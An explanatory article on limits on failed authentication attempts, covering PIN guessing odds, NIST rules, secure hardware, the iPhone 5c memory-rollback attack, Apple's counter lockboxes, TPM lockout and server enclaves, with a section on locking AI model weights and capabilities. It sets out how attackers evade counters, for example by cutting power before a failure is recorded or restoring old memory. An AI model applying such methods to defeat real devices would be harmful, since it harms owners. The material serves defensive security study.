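# Lockout and self-destruct after failed authentication attempts, and their use in AI systems

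## Authentication, guessing and the limit on failed attempts

A bank card stops accepting its PIN after a few wrong entries. At the British bank Halifax, three mistakes in a shop lock the PIN and three at a cash machine block it, according to Halifax's *Help with PIN issues*. Nationwide's *What to do if your PIN is locked* explains that somebody else may be trying to use the account. Barclays' *My debit card PIN is locked or not working* specifies that the mistakes have to come in a row. This is an attempt limit, a set number of consecutive failed authentication attempts after which a system does more than refuse the latest one. Phones, online accounts and smart cards have such limits too, and they might also help to guard AI systems whose abilities would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

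The standard terms for a PIN check at a till come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the rules for logging in to American government systems and last revised them in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). The person entering the PIN is the claimant, whose identity is not yet confirmed. The PIN is the secret, and the chip or bank computer that checks it is the verifier. NIST's *Glossary* defines authentication as the process by which a claimant proves control of the things that belong to an account, and so shows that he or she is the account's holder. An attempt fails when the claimant submits a wrong secret, and the attempt counter is the stored number of failures since the last success or reset.

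The word "claimant" covers both the customer and a thief, and at the keypad the bank can tell them apart only by the digits they type. A thief with a stolen card already has one of the two things the bank asks for and lacks only the PIN.

EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022), part of the technical standard for chip payment cards, sets out the exchange between till and chip. The till sends the typed digits to the chip, which compares them with a reference PIN in its memory. If they differ, the chip reports the failure and the state of its "PIN Try Counter". The Czech Banking Association's *PIN try counter* explains that this counter runs downwards, so its value is the number of tries left. Other systems count failures upwards, which gives the same information if the limit is known. The documentation for Keycard, a smart card from outside banking, states that a correct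 PIN resets the counter and that, once the counter reaches zero, the card gives the same "blocked" answer to every PIN, including the correct one. If the correct PIN still worked after the limit, a thief could keep guessing.

Halifax customers who lock their PIN in a shop can unlock it at a cash machine by typing the correct PIN and choosing an unlock option. This probably works because two verifiers check the PIN, each with its own counter. Enfuce's card-processing documentation distinguishes an "online" check, in which the bank or its processor verifies the PIN and counts the attempts, from an "offline" check, in which the chip does both without contacting the bank. When the chip locks, the bank's own check still works. Once the bank has recognised its customer, it can send the chip a protected command that resets the PIN Try Counter to its limit, which EMVCo's standard allows the card's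 issuer to do. Because attempts are counted separately by each verifier, a thief can use up the tries at each one when guessing the same PIN.

### Online and offline guessing

A four-digit PIN has only ten thousand possible values, and a computer could try all of them almost instantly. The PIN protects the account because the system counts failed attempts and allows only a few. Without that limit, it would offer almost no protection, and the same is true of any secret short enough to remember easily and type quickly. The number of attempts a system can safely allow depends on the length of the secret and on how people choose it.

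A limit on failed attempts works only if every guess has to pass through a verifier that can count it and refuse it. This is the case in online guessing, where the attacker poses as a claimant and submits one guess after another to the genuine verifier. In offline guessing, the attacker obtains data to test guesses against and does so on a machine of their choice, where nothing counts the attempts.

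The usual example of offline guessing is a stolen password file. A well-run website stores a hash of each customer's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a mathematical function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a customer logs in, the site hashes the typed password and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who copies the file can hash likely passwords on their own computer and compare them with the stored values in the same way. According to NIST's *How Do I Create a Good Password?*, a 2025 guide for the general public, a modern PC can make 100 billion guesses per second. Most login pages lock a visitor out after a few wrong passwords, but NIST says attackers usually wait for a data leak instead of guessing through the login page.

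Websites can make offline guessing harder. NIST requires them to use hashing schemes that make each guess take more computation, and to mix a random value (a "salt") into each password before hashing it, so that two customers with the same password have different hashes. These measures slow an attacker down but don't limit the number of guesses, so a patient attacker with enough computers can keep going indefinitely. According to NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, even with these measures a password has to be orders of magnitude more complex to resist offline guessing than to resist online guessing alone.

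NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* sets a minimum of 15 characters for a password that a website checks centrally and that is the only proof of identity. The minimum is four for a PIN that only unlocks a key inside the user's own device, provided that something limits consecutive failures. A central password file is a tempting target because stealing it exposes every customer at once, while a single device exposes only one customer, and only to someone who can reach it.

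The card industry's use of "offline" can be confusing here. An "offline PIN" is one that the chip checks without contacting the bank. A thief who tries PINs on such a card is still guessing online in the security sense, because each guess goes to the real verifier, the chip, which counts every try. To guess offline, the thief would have to extract the reference PIN, or something derived from it, from the chip.

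A limit on failed attempts protects only against online guessing. It does not stop a criminal who tricks a customer into typing a password on a fake website, or who records the customer's keystrokes, because the criminal can then give the real verifier the correct password on the first attempt, and no failure is counted. NIST points out that such attacks work equally well on long and short passwords.

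### Secure hardware

A thief who has the chip also has its counter, but a bank's central counter is out of reach. NIST calls these two arrangements local and central verification. It considers limits on guessing particularly hard to enforce locally because some devices have little ability to store a record of failures securely. If the count is kept in ordinary memory, whoever holds the device can try to change it. The same is true of cryptographic keys, the secret values needed to read encrypted data.

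Secure hardware addresses this problem. It is a chip or module designed to keep keys and counters out of reach of the rest of the machine and, in better products, of a person with tools. It comes in several forms.

- A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip, like the one in a bank card, that stores secrets and does its own computing with them.
- A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate computer in a protective case, in which banks and other organisations keep their most important keys and use them without taking them out.
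- A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a walled-off area of a processor in which a program can run while the rest of the machine's software, normally including the operating system, cannot read its memory.

A related device, the trusted platform module (TPM), is a chip in many laptops and servers that helps a machine check its own software at start-up and encrypt its disk. The boundaries between these categories are loose, and NIST gives the TPM as an example of a trusted execution environment in one place but lists the two side by side in another.

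Secure hardware can also help against offline guessing. NIST recommends that a website process its password hashes once more with a secret key, and that it store and use this key in protected hardware, separate from the hashes. Testing guesses offline is then impractical for a thief who copies only the hashes, as long as the key stays secret.

*Tamper Resistance*, a textbook chapter on tamper-resistant devices, reports that many of those on the market are insecure. The best modules in banking and government withstand every known kind of physical attack, and fail only when people run insecure software on them or connect them to insecure equipment. Even with a secure chip, the attempt limit may protect a disk's master key only until someone first enters the correct password. Some designs use the chip only to limit password guesses. After the correct password, the chip copies the master key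 into the computer's main memory, where an attacker can often read it by chilling the memory with freezing spray and restarting the machine.

### AI systems as the thing to protect

A current AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. A training process gradually adjusts the weights, using enormous quantities of text and other data, until the model's outputs become useful. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the weights, so anyone with a usable copy and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission.

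Most people who use the leading models use hosted models, which means the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The customer signs in to an account, sends a request and gets the output back. Software can do the same with an API key, a long random string that identifies the customer to the server. This is central verification again, and the company can count failed attempts much as a bank does. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download. A downloaded model requires no account, and it has no verifier unless somebody has built one into the model or the machine that runs it.

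That machine normally contains AI accelerators, which are chips designed to do vast numbers of multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best known. The largest models need many accelerators working together in a data centre, so a lock could conceivably be built into the chip itself.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It alters the weights and costs a small fraction as much as the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model to draft letters in its house style, while somebody else might do it to make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning may also remove any lock that consists of learned behaviour, since that behaviour came from training.

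A sensitive capability is something a model can do that its developer or a government would want to reserve for authorised people, because others could use it to cause harm. The clearest current example is in cyber security. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working code to exploit them is as valuable to criminals as to the engineers who repair the software. Attack and defence involve mostly the same steps, so a developer who removes the ability also takes it from the defenders. The developer can instead lock the ability, which leaves it in the model but requires proof of identity from anyone who wants to use it.

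The distinction between online and offline guessing also applies to AI. Someone who tries passwords on another customer's account with a hosted model is guessing online. Someone who has copied an encrypted file of weights can test keys offline, where no counter limits the number of attempts. Someone who has copied unencrypted weights can use them without guessing a password or key.

### Wrong codes, tampering and missing authorization

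A system can shut itself off in response to wrong codes, physical tampering, or the absence of an expected permission. People often conflate these triggers, although each requires a different mechanism and affects different people.

When a claimant submits a wrong code, the verifier rejects it. The system counts failures because a single one is weak evidence of an attack, since honest people also mistype. When the count reaches the limit, the system may respond with anything from forcing a wait to erasing a key.

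A rejected code is also different from a refused request. When a hosted model declines to write malicious software, the customer may have authenticated successfully. The refusal concerns what the customer is allowed to do, so there is no reason to add it to a count of failed attempts like the one kept on a bank card.

Physical tampering does not involve a claimant submitting a code. Sensors detect that somebody is opening, drilling or freezing the device, and the device responds immediately, usually by erasing its keys. *Tamper Resistance* describes how early hardware security modules ran the power supply for the key memory through switches on the lid, so that opening the lid wiped the keys. This happened whenever maintenance crews changed the batteries, and the staff in charge of the keys then had to reload them. Later products added temperature alarms, because cold helps memory chips keep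 their contents after the power goes. But a module that destroys itself when frozen may not survive ordinary delivery, since an aircraft hold can fall to −40°C. A higher attempt limit would not prevent these false alarms, because forgotten passwords do not cause them.

A dead man's switch responds to missing authorization rather than to failed attempts. It stops a system unless fresh authorization keeps arriving, such as a signed permission that the owner must renew every week. It needs a trustworthy clock or some other measure of use, whereas an attempt limit needs a trustworthy counter. It can also stop a system that nobody is attacking, if the network fails or the person who signs the permissions is ill.

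If an intruder takes control of a server on which a powerful model is already unlocked and running, and leaves the case shut, neither an attempt limit nor a tamper sensor will trigger. The rightful operator has already entered the correct code, so the intruder does not need to guess it. A dead man's switch would eventually stop the model if the intruder could not renew the model's permission to run.

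## How many attempts to allow

Every attempt limit leaves an attacker a few free guesses. A short calculation gives the chance that one of them succeeds.

### Random secrets

Suppose a bank's computer picks a four-digit PIN at random, so all N = 10,000 values are equally likely. A thief's first guess is right with probability 1/N. The thief needs a second guess only if the first was wrong, which has probability (N − 1)/N, and then chooses among the N − 1 remaining values. The probability of succeeding on the second guess is therefore (N − 1)/N × 1/(N − 1) = 1/N. The same cancellation happens for every later guess, so the thief's total chance of success after k different guesses is k/N.

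An attacker who gets ten tries at a random four-digit PIN has a 0.1% chance of guessing it (10 in 10,000). With a hundred tries at a random six-digit code, the chance is 0.01% (100 in 1,000,000). Each extra random digit allows ten times as many attempts for the same risk.

The k in this formula must count every attempt the attacker can make, across all verifiers. *A birthday present every eleven wallets?* (Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson, 2012) puts the usual total for a bank card at six: three with a hand-held card reader and three at a cash machine. Having six attempts instead of three raises a thief's chance of guessing a random PIN from 0.03% to 0.06%.

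One-time codes, such as those a website sends by text message, change between attempts, so the attacker can't rule out values already tried. With N possible codes, the chance of guessing correctly within k attempts is then 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ, which is almost exactly k/N when k is much smaller than N. NIST requires the verifier to keep counting failures when it issues a new code. Otherwise an attacker could request a new code after every few guesses and never reach the limit.

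### Secrets that people choose

People choose some secrets more often than others, so a sensible attacker tries the most common ones first. If p₁ is the share of users with the most common secret, p₂ the share with the next most common, and so on, then k guesses succeed with probability p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ. If all N possible secrets are equally common, this is k/N.

Bonneau (2012), in *The science of guessing*, measured these shares for passwords. With Yahoo's cooperation, he collected data in front of its login servers for 48 hours in May 2011 and counted how often each password occurred among 69.3 million users. The collecting server hashed every password with a secret random value that no longer existed by the time of the analysis, so he could see how common a password was without learning what it was. The most common one belonged to 1.08% of users, so trying it on a Yahoo account was about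 as likely to succeed as guessing a secret drawn at random from 93 values.

The University of Cambridge summarised the result as one per cent of passwords being guessable within ten attempts. If anything, this understates the weakness, since the most common password alone accounts for more than one per cent. Bonneau expresses strength in bits, where n bits means that an attacker does as well as they would against a value chosen at random from 2ⁿ possibilities. By that measure, the passwords offered fewer than 10 bits (1,024 values) against online guessing. He also found surprisingly little variation between groups of users. People who had registered a payment card chose passwords that were hardly better than anyone else's, and tailoring the list of guesses to a particular population would at most double an attacker's efficiency.

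For *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* (2020), Markert, Bailey and colleagues asked 1,220 people to choose a PIN on a smartphone, after telling them that it would unlock the phone and protect their data. Of these, 851 chose four-digit PINs and 369 chose six-digit PINs. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows nothing about the owner and tries PINs from most to least common in older data. They reported results for 10, 30 and 100 guesses, to match the limits and waiting times on phones at the time. The table compares the attacker's success rates against people's first choices with the chance of guessing a random PIN, which is k/N.

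| Guesses | Four digits, chosen | Four digits, random | Six digits, chosen | Six digits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6% | 0.1% | 6.5% | 0.001% |
| 30 | 7.6% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 16.2% | 1% | 13.3% | 0.01% |

With ten guesses, an attacker opens 46 times as many phones with four-digit PINs as they would if the PINs were random, and 6,500 times as many with six-digit PINs. The attacker's success rate did not differ significantly between the two lengths at any of the three limits, although two more digits would cut it to a hundredth if PINs were random. People's choices of six-digit PINs are concentrated on a few obvious ones, such as 123456. The researchers suspect that people can draw on many dates for four digits but on fewer natural sequences for six, or that the extra length makes them feel safe enough to be careless.

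These PINs come from a five-minute online study, mostly of younger Americans, and people may choose differently on their own phones, though some participants said they had entered their real PIN.

The distribution of PINs also affects how much a lower limit helps. Reducing the limit from ten attempts to six cuts an attacker's chance of guessing a random PIN by 40%, but for the six-digit PINs in this study it cuts the chance only from 6.5% to 6.2%. Almost all the successes come from the first few guesses, such as 123456, which no usable limit would prevent.

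A designer can instead use a blocklist to forbid popular PINs. When Markert and colleagues blocked the 2,740 most common four-digit PINs, 100 guesses found the PIN of just one participant out of 127, against 17% in a control group with no blocklist. A hundred random guesses among the 7,260 permitted PINs would succeed 1.4% of the time, so the participants' PINs were about as hard to guess as random ones, although a single success is weak evidence. The blocklist caused participants some frustration. It rejected the first choice of 88 of them, and setting a PIN took about 25 seconds instead of 8. The researchers suggest blocking about a tenth of all possible PINs as a compromise.

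NIST says a blocklist should be long enough to keep users from choosing passwords that an attacker would probably try before reaching the attempt limit, and that a much longer list adds little. A limit of ten guesses needs a list of more than ten, because an attacker who knows the list skips it and starts with the most popular choices that remain. In the PIN study, an attacker could still guess 3% of the PINs within ten tries when the list had 27 entries, which is not significantly fewer than with no list. Apple's list of 274 did no better. iPhone owners can also dismiss its warning, and 19 of the 28 participants who saw a copy of the four-digit warning did so.

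All of these figures assume an attacker who knows nothing about the victim, but a wallet thief usually knows the victim's date of birth. Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson had no real bank PINs to study, so they surveyed more than 1,100 cardholders about how they had chosen theirs and combined the answers with data on other four-digit codes. According to Help Net Security's *Self-selected PINs aren’t that hard to guess*, about 64% of respondents had a PIN with no apparent pattern and 23% used a date, with nearly a third of that 23% using their own birthday. Over 99% of respondents carried their date of birth in the same wallet or purse as their cards.

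Bonneau and colleagues estimate that a competent thief can use a card from one in every 18 stolen wallets, or one in 11 if the bank allows PINs like 1234. If all PINs were random, six guesses at a card would succeed for about one wallet in 1,700. A blocklist can't do much about PINs based on birthdays, because the dates differ from person to person. About a third of the respondents with several cards used the same PIN for all of them, which gives the thief more tries at that PIN with each card.

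### Many targets

The chance that an attacker gets into at least one device grows with the number of devices they can try. If the chance of success is p against each of m separate targets, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With random four-digit PINs and a limit of ten attempts, the chance is 0.1% for one phone, but 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, for 1,000 phones. With PINs like those in the study by Markert and colleagues, where ten guesses succeed 4.6% of the time, an attacker needs only 15 phones for a better than even chance of unlocking at least one.

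A thief has to get hold of 15 phones first, but an attacker can reach many online accounts from one place and often doesn't care which one opens. According to Bonneau, the best strategy for such an attacker is to try the most common password on every account, then the next most common, and so on. At the rate he measured at Yahoo, one guess at each of 1,000 accounts would open about 11. The rest would each have a single failure on record, which looks like a typing mistake. It makes no difference to this attack whether the limit per account is 3 or 100. The verifier could only notice it by comparing attempts across accounts, for example by looking for many failures from the same network address.

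The operator of a large service should therefore consider the total number of accounts when choosing a limit. Suppose a million accounts are protected only by random six-digit codes and the service allows 100 attempts at each. An attacker who uses every attempt can expect to get into 100 accounts. To reduce that to one, the operator could allow only one attempt per account, which customers would not tolerate, or keep the 100 attempts and lengthen the code to eight digits.

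### Resetting the counter

NIST recommends clearing the count of failed attempts after a successful login. Otherwise, somebody who mistypes a password once a week would reach a limit of 100 in less than two years, despite logging in correctly every day.

But the reset also helps an attacker who can wait. A flatmate who can pick up a phone every night, and knows that it locks after ten wrong PINs, can try nine and put it back. When the owner unlocks the phone in the morning, the counter returns to zero, and the flatmate has another nine tries the next night. The flatmate has an even chance of finding a random four-digit PIN within about 18 months and is certain to find it within about three years. PINs that owners choose are easier to guess. The first 100 guesses found 16% of the four-digit PINs in the study, and the flatmate can make that many in 12 nights.

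One-time codes have the same weakness. An attacker who already has the password, and who makes 99 guesses at a six-digit code between the owner's daily logins, has about a 3.5% chance of getting in over a year. NIST's rules at least prevent the attacker from resetting the code's count by entering the correct password, because a successful login clears past failures only for the authenticators (such as a password or a code generator) used in that login. A designer could add another counter that no success ever clears, with a much higher limit, or show the owner how many attempts have failed since the last login, which would make the flatmate's nine failures every night easy to notice.

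### NIST's limits

In 2012 there was no agreed limit on guesses. Bonneau noted that usability studies recommended ten, American federal guidelines recommended three, and many real systems had no limit.

The July 2025 guidelines set a general maximum of 100 consecutive failures for each authenticator on an account. At that point the verifier must disable the authenticator, and the user has to register it with the account again before using it. If the excessive attempts involve two authenticators, the verifier must disable both. Government agencies may choose a lower limit.

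NIST says it chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the chance that people would reach the limit and need to recover their accounts. Its example is 100 attempts at a six-digit one-time code, the 0.01% case above. The limit makes sense only with NIST's other requirements, and it would be far too high for a four-digit PIN. Passwords must be complex enough that a verifier can allow a reasonable number of attempts without a significant chance of a correct guess, and the blocklist must exclude the most popular ones.

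For PINs and passwords that unlock a key inside the user's own device, NIST allows at most ten consecutive failures. After that, the device must stop accepting the secret for authentication, and the user has to log in some other way. With a four-digit PIN, the shortest NIST allows (it recommends six digits), ten attempts give an attacker a 0.1% chance of guessing a random PIN and probably a chance of several per cent if the user chose it. This is a much weaker guarantee than in the one-time code example, but the attacker also needs the device.

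Fingerprint and face recognition have their own limits because they sometimes reject the rightful user or accept a stranger. NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons. After five consecutive failures, the system must impose a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must disable the biometric. These limits rise to 10 and 100 if the sensor can detect fakes, such as a photograph of the user's face. If each of 50 attempts had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, a stranger would get in about 0.5% of the time. The chance is probably lower if the stranger keeps trying the same finger, but it is much higher if they have a good copy of the owner's fingerprint.

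### Random keys

The case for an attempt limit gets weaker as the secret gets longer. NIST requires a limit for one-time codes of less than 64 bits. A random 64-bit value is one of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. An attacker who sent a server a million guesses per second for a century would have a 0.017% chance of finding it, close to the 0.01% chance of guessing a six-digit code in 100 tries.

Modern encryption commonly uses 128-bit keys, and NIST's minimum for authentication keys is 112 bits. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, so the same century of guessing would have about a 1 in 10²³ chance of finding a random one. A limit of ten attempts would reduce this to about 3 in 10³⁸, which makes no practical difference.

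Offline guessing is also impractical. A billion PCs, each testing 100 billion keys per second, would need about 54 billion years for a 50% chance of finding the key. An attempt limit on such a key may still alert the owner to a break-in attempt, but it adds almost no protection against guessing and risks locking out the rightful user.

This holds only if the key is random. A program that computes a 128-bit key from a four-digit PIN alone can produce only 10,000 different keys, and an attacker who knows the program will try just those. A random 128-bit key takes 32 characters to write in hexadecimal, and hardly anyone can memorise that. People usually store such a key on a device and unlock it with a short PIN, so the device needs an attempt limit for the PIN even though the key itself doesn't.

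## How a device or server keeps a count that cannot be reset

Besides typing PINs, a thief who holds a phone can switch it off at a chosen moment, open it, and read or rewrite any memory chip that has no protection of its own. If any of this lowers the count of failed attempts, or keeps a failure from being counted, a limit of ten attempts will not stop the thief from making more.

The usual defence is to tie the encryption key to a secret inside the device's hardware, record each attempt before checking the PIN, and clear the count only if the PIN is correct.

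### Why the order of the steps matters

The first step forces the thief to guess on the device itself. If the phone computed its encryption key from the PIN alone, the thief could guess offline, so the phone mixes the PIN with a long random secret that never leaves its main chip. On iPhones this secret is the UID, which the factory fuses into each chip. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, software on the phone can use the chip to encrypt or decrypt with keys made from the UID, but it can't extract those keys. Someone who moves the storage to another phone can't read the files there, even with the correct PIN.

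The second step is easy to get wrong because the opposite order seems more natural. A programmer might have the device check the PIN first and add one to the count if the PIN was wrong. The device then rejects a wrong PIN a moment before it records the failure. A thief who can recognise the rejection and cut the power in that moment rules out one PIN without raising the count. Writing to permanent memory takes a little time, so the gap may be long enough for the thief to do this. At one guess a minute, including the restart, trying all 10,000 PINs would take about a week.

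If the device adds one to the count before it checks a guess, a thief can no longer avoid the count by cutting the power. A thief who cuts it before the write learns nothing, because the device hasn't checked the guess yet, and one who cuts it after the write has already used an attempt. The device also has to confirm that the write succeeded before it checks the guess, or a thief who can block writes gets uncounted guesses again. The drawback for honest users is small, since they lose one attempt if the battery dies between the write and the end of the check.

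The system has to clear the count only after it confirms that the PIN is correct. If the power fails between these two steps, the count stays one too high until the next correct PIN, which does little harm. A restart or a flat battery must never clear the count, because a thief can cause either at will.

### Rollback and the iPhone 5c

These steps still fail if the thief can restore an old count. The best-known example is an iPhone 5c that the FBI recovered from a terrorist suspect in December 2015. Two months later, the FBI said it could not unlock the phone. A judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable some of the phone's protections, and Apple refused. Several outside experts suggested a rollback, which returns the phone's memory to an earlier state and so erases the record of failed attempts. The FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters in March 2016 that the method "doesn't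 work". The Justice Department dropped its case against Apple that month, after getting into the phone without Apple's help.

Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, showed that rollback worked on the iPhone 5c. The phone had the first of the four steps. Its key depended on a UID inside the main chip, so every guess needed that chip. But the phone kept its count of failures in a separate flash memory chip, with the rest of its stored data. Skorobogatov saved the contents of that chip, entered six wrong passcodes, and restored the saved contents, after which the phone accepted another six. He stopped at six each time because the next attempt would have required a one-minute wait. An owner could also set the phone to erase its data after ten failures, but the count never reached ten.

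The phone lacked freshness, meaning that its main chip couldn't tell the newest contents of the memory from older contents it had also written. Encryption and digital signatures don't provide freshness, because the old contents are genuine and so still decrypt correctly and carry a valid signature.

With one memory chip, each round of six guesses took Skorobogatov about 90 seconds, so trying every four-digit passcode would take about 40 hours. He then found a way to make fully working copies of the chip. An attacker can restore one copy while another is in the phone, which cuts each round to 45 seconds. Finding a four-digit passcode then takes at most about 20 hours, and finding a six-digit one at most about three months. An attacker who starts with the 100 most popular PINs can try them all in about 13 minutes. The parts cost less than $100, but the work required considerable skill.

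Flash memory wears out as it is rewritten, which could have unintentionally limited how many passcodes an attacker could try. Trying every four-digit passcode on the original chip would take up to 1,667 restores, and such chips survive a few thousand. Trying every six-digit passcode could take more than 160,000, which would very likely destroy the chip before the attacker found the right one. An attacker can avoid this limit by making as many working copies of the chip as needed.

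Skorobogatov tested only the iPhone 5c, but he thought the same approach could work on models up to the iPhone 6 Plus, which used the same type of memory chip. As a defence, he recommended that the main chip and the memory authenticate each other with a challenge and response. One side sends a fresh random number and the other has to return the correct response, so replaying a recording of an earlier exchange does not work.

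### Apple's counter lockboxes

Apple moved the count out of ordinary storage in stages. From the iPhone 5s onwards, iPhones contain a Secure Enclave, a small separate processor that handles keys and passcodes. It has its own permanent memory, connected by separate wires, which the phone's main processor can't reach. In earlier models this memory is a chip without security features, so only the separate wiring protects it. Devices with an A12 or later processor instead use a Secure Storage Component, a second security chip with its own secret key and tamper detection. It connects to the Secure Enclave over an encrypted and authenticated link.

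Devices that Apple first released in autumn 2020 or later have a second version of this chip, which adds "counter lockboxes". A lockbox holds a counter, a maximum number of attempts, a random salt, and a verifier for checking the passcode. When somebody types a passcode, the two chips go through these steps:

1. The Secure Enclave combines the passcode with the UID and sends the result to the storage chip.
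2. The storage chip adds one to the lockbox's counter.
3. If the new count exceeds the maximum, the storage chip erases the lockbox.
4. Otherwise it computes a verifier from the value it received, its own secret key and the salt, and compares this with the stored verifier.
5. If the two match, it sends back a secret value that the phone needs to decrypt the user's data, and sets the counter to zero.

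This is the count-before-check rule in hardware. A thief who cuts the power after the second step has still used up an attempt. The count is also stored inside the chip that does the checking, so restoring the phone's main storage doesn't affect it. To roll it back, the thief would have to change the count inside a chip that Apple designed to detect tampering. Even reading out the lockbox would not be enough to guess the passcode offline, because each guess also needs the UID from one chip and the secret key from the other. Apple says that the storage chip can reveal the passcode only through attempts from its paired Secure Enclave, so a thief can't connect it to a laptop and guess from there.

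Phones with this hardware are on sale, but the account of how well the design resists attack is Apple's own, and a flaw in either chip could undermine that resistance.

Besides resetting the count, rollback can make an old passcode valid again, which is a problem if the user changed it because somebody had seen it. Apple therefore uses the same protected storage to invalidate old data when a user changes the passcode, removes a fingerprint or erases the phone.

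The Secure Enclave's working memory needs protection too, because it is part of the phone's general memory and too large to fit inside the processor. According to Apple (2026), each block of this memory in newer chips carries a number that changes with every write, and a tree of checks covers all these numbers. The top of the tree stays inside the Secure Enclave. If someone puts back an old block with its old number, the tree no longer matches and the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts. A small amount of memory that cannot be rolled back is therefore enough to protect the much larger amount outside the Secure Enclave.

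### Lockout in the TPM

Many programs and users share the trusted platform module (TPM) in a Windows PC, and each can create keys in it and protect them with PINs or passwords. Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals* explains that a separate count of failed attempts for every key isn't practical, so the TPM keeps one count for all of them.

The TPM's shared count falls with time, and a correct password leaves it unchanged. If a correct password cleared the count, an attacker could create a key with a known password, guess passwords for somebody else's key until the count was just below the limit, and then unlock their own key to reset it. They could repeat this forever.

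Windows sets a TPM 2.0 to lock after 32 failures and to subtract one failure every 10 minutes. While locked, the TPM returns a lockout error for every attempt to use a protected key, whether or not the password is right. After 10 minutes, the count drops to 31 and the TPM accepts another attempt. After 320 minutes without a failure, the count returns to zero. An administrator can reset the count immediately with the TPM's owner password, but entering a wrong owner password blocks further reset attempts for 24 hours.

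This slows a thief but never completely stops the guessing. After the first 32 guesses, a thief who leaves the PC running gets 144 a day, or about 52,600 in the first year, which covers 5.3% of all six-digit PINs. Older versions of Windows allowed shorter PINs and could be set to subtract a failure only every two hours, which Microsoft calculates as about 4,415 guesses a year. Trying every four-digit PIN at that rate would take a little over two years. When Microsoft raised the minimum PIN length for BitLocker, its disk encryption, to six characters, it shortened the wait to help people who mistype.

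This was a good trade-off for random PINs, because it reduces the thief's chance of guessing the PIN in the first year from 44% to 5.3%. It works less well for PINs that people choose, because their six-digit PINs are about as easy to guess as their four-digit ones, and a thief can try the 100 most common in about 11 hours. A flatmate with access only at night could make 31 guesses each time without triggering a lockout and would finish the same list on the fourth night. Unlike on a phone, the owner's logins wouldn't help the flatmate, but the hours between visits would.

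The design needs a clock that a thief can't speed up, as well as a counter, because a faster clock could shorten the waits. Windows doesn't require the count to fall while the PC is switched off or hibernating, so a locked TPM may still be locked after the PC has been off for a weekend.

According to a reader's comment on Microsoft's *TPM Lockout*, the TPM 2.0 specification requires the chip to add one failure to its count at start-up if it did not shut down cleanly the last time. The extra failure makes up for a wrong guess that the chip may not have recorded before losing power. As a result, people whose PCs crash often can accumulate failures without mistyping anything.

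Because the count is shared, a misbehaving program could lock every protected key on the machine. TPM 2.0 allows exceptions for keys that have no password to guess. BitLocker can start Windows with such a key even during a lockout, unless the owner has set it to require a PIN.

### Counters on servers

A key stored only on a phone is lost with the phone. People who want to recover encrypted backups after losing a device, or use the same key on several devices, can keep the key on a server behind a password. But the company that runs the server, or anyone who breaks into it, may then be able to guess the password offline.

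*Keys in the Clouds* (Kurnikov, Mannan and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype that keeps the keys and the guess limit inside secure hardware on the server. It uses Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment whose protected areas are called enclaves. Before sending a password, the user's device requests signed proof from the processor of which program is running in the enclave. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could replace the program with one that doesn't count guesses.

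The enclave makes the user wait after each failure, and the wait grows exponentially. If it starts at one second and doubles every time, the total wait after n failures is 2ⁿ − 1 seconds, which is 12 days for twenty failures and 34 years for thirty. A correct password resets the wait to its starting value. Since strangers could keep somebody out of an account by entering wrong passwords, Kurnikov and colleagues expect the operator to limit attempts outside the enclave as well.

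An enclave has no permanent memory, so it encrypts its data and gives it to the server to store. An intruder who controls the server can later return an old version, as Skorobogatov did with the iPhone. To detect this, SGX offers monotonic counters, which are numbers in hardware that can go up but never down. The enclave raises the counter each time it saves and includes the new value in the saved data. When it loads the data, it compares the saved value with the counter. If the saved value is lower, the data is an old version.

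#### Backups and additional servers

Backups conflict with this protection because restoring a backup is a rollback. If the enclave rejects all old data, a hardware failure destroys every user's keys. If it accepts any backup, an intruder can guess until the waits get long, restore the backup and start again. A designer could allow a fixed number of restores and have another protected machine count them. With a limit of k attempts and r permitted restores, an attacker gets at most k(r + 1) guesses, so ten attempts and three restores would allow 40.

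Adding servers can also give an attacker more guesses. A busy service needs several servers, and each may hold a copy of a user's key. If five servers each allow ten attempts and count them separately, an attacker gets 50. Kurnikov and colleagues require that neither backups nor extra servers increase the rate of guessing.

The service can avoid multiplying the allowed guesses by assigning each user to a single server, but users then can't reach their keys when that server fails. It can also make the copies agree. With five servers, it could require at least three to record an attempt before any of them checks it. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one server, so at least one of the three that handle the next attempt has a record of the last one. The servers need to number their updates to identify the latest count. If three of the five are unreachable, the other two must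 refuse everybody, including rightful users, because the missing servers may have recorded attempts that the other two did not.

The servers in such a group still need protection against rollback. Suppose servers 1, 2 and 3 record a failure and servers 3, 4 and 5 handle the next attempt. Of the servers handling that attempt, only server 3 has a record of the failure. If an intruder returns server 3 to its state before the failure, all three will handle the attempt as if the failure had not happened.

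The prototype shows that a server can enforce a guess limit against its own operator. It handled about 6,000 signatures a second on one desktop PC, which is fast enough for real use. The protection depends on SGX. Kurnikov and colleagues assume that an intruder can't defeat the enclave, but concede that a well-funded intruder with physical access might.

### Hardware that wears out

An attacker may find a way to change a counter's record of use. Two lines of research try to avoid counters by making each attempt use up something physical.

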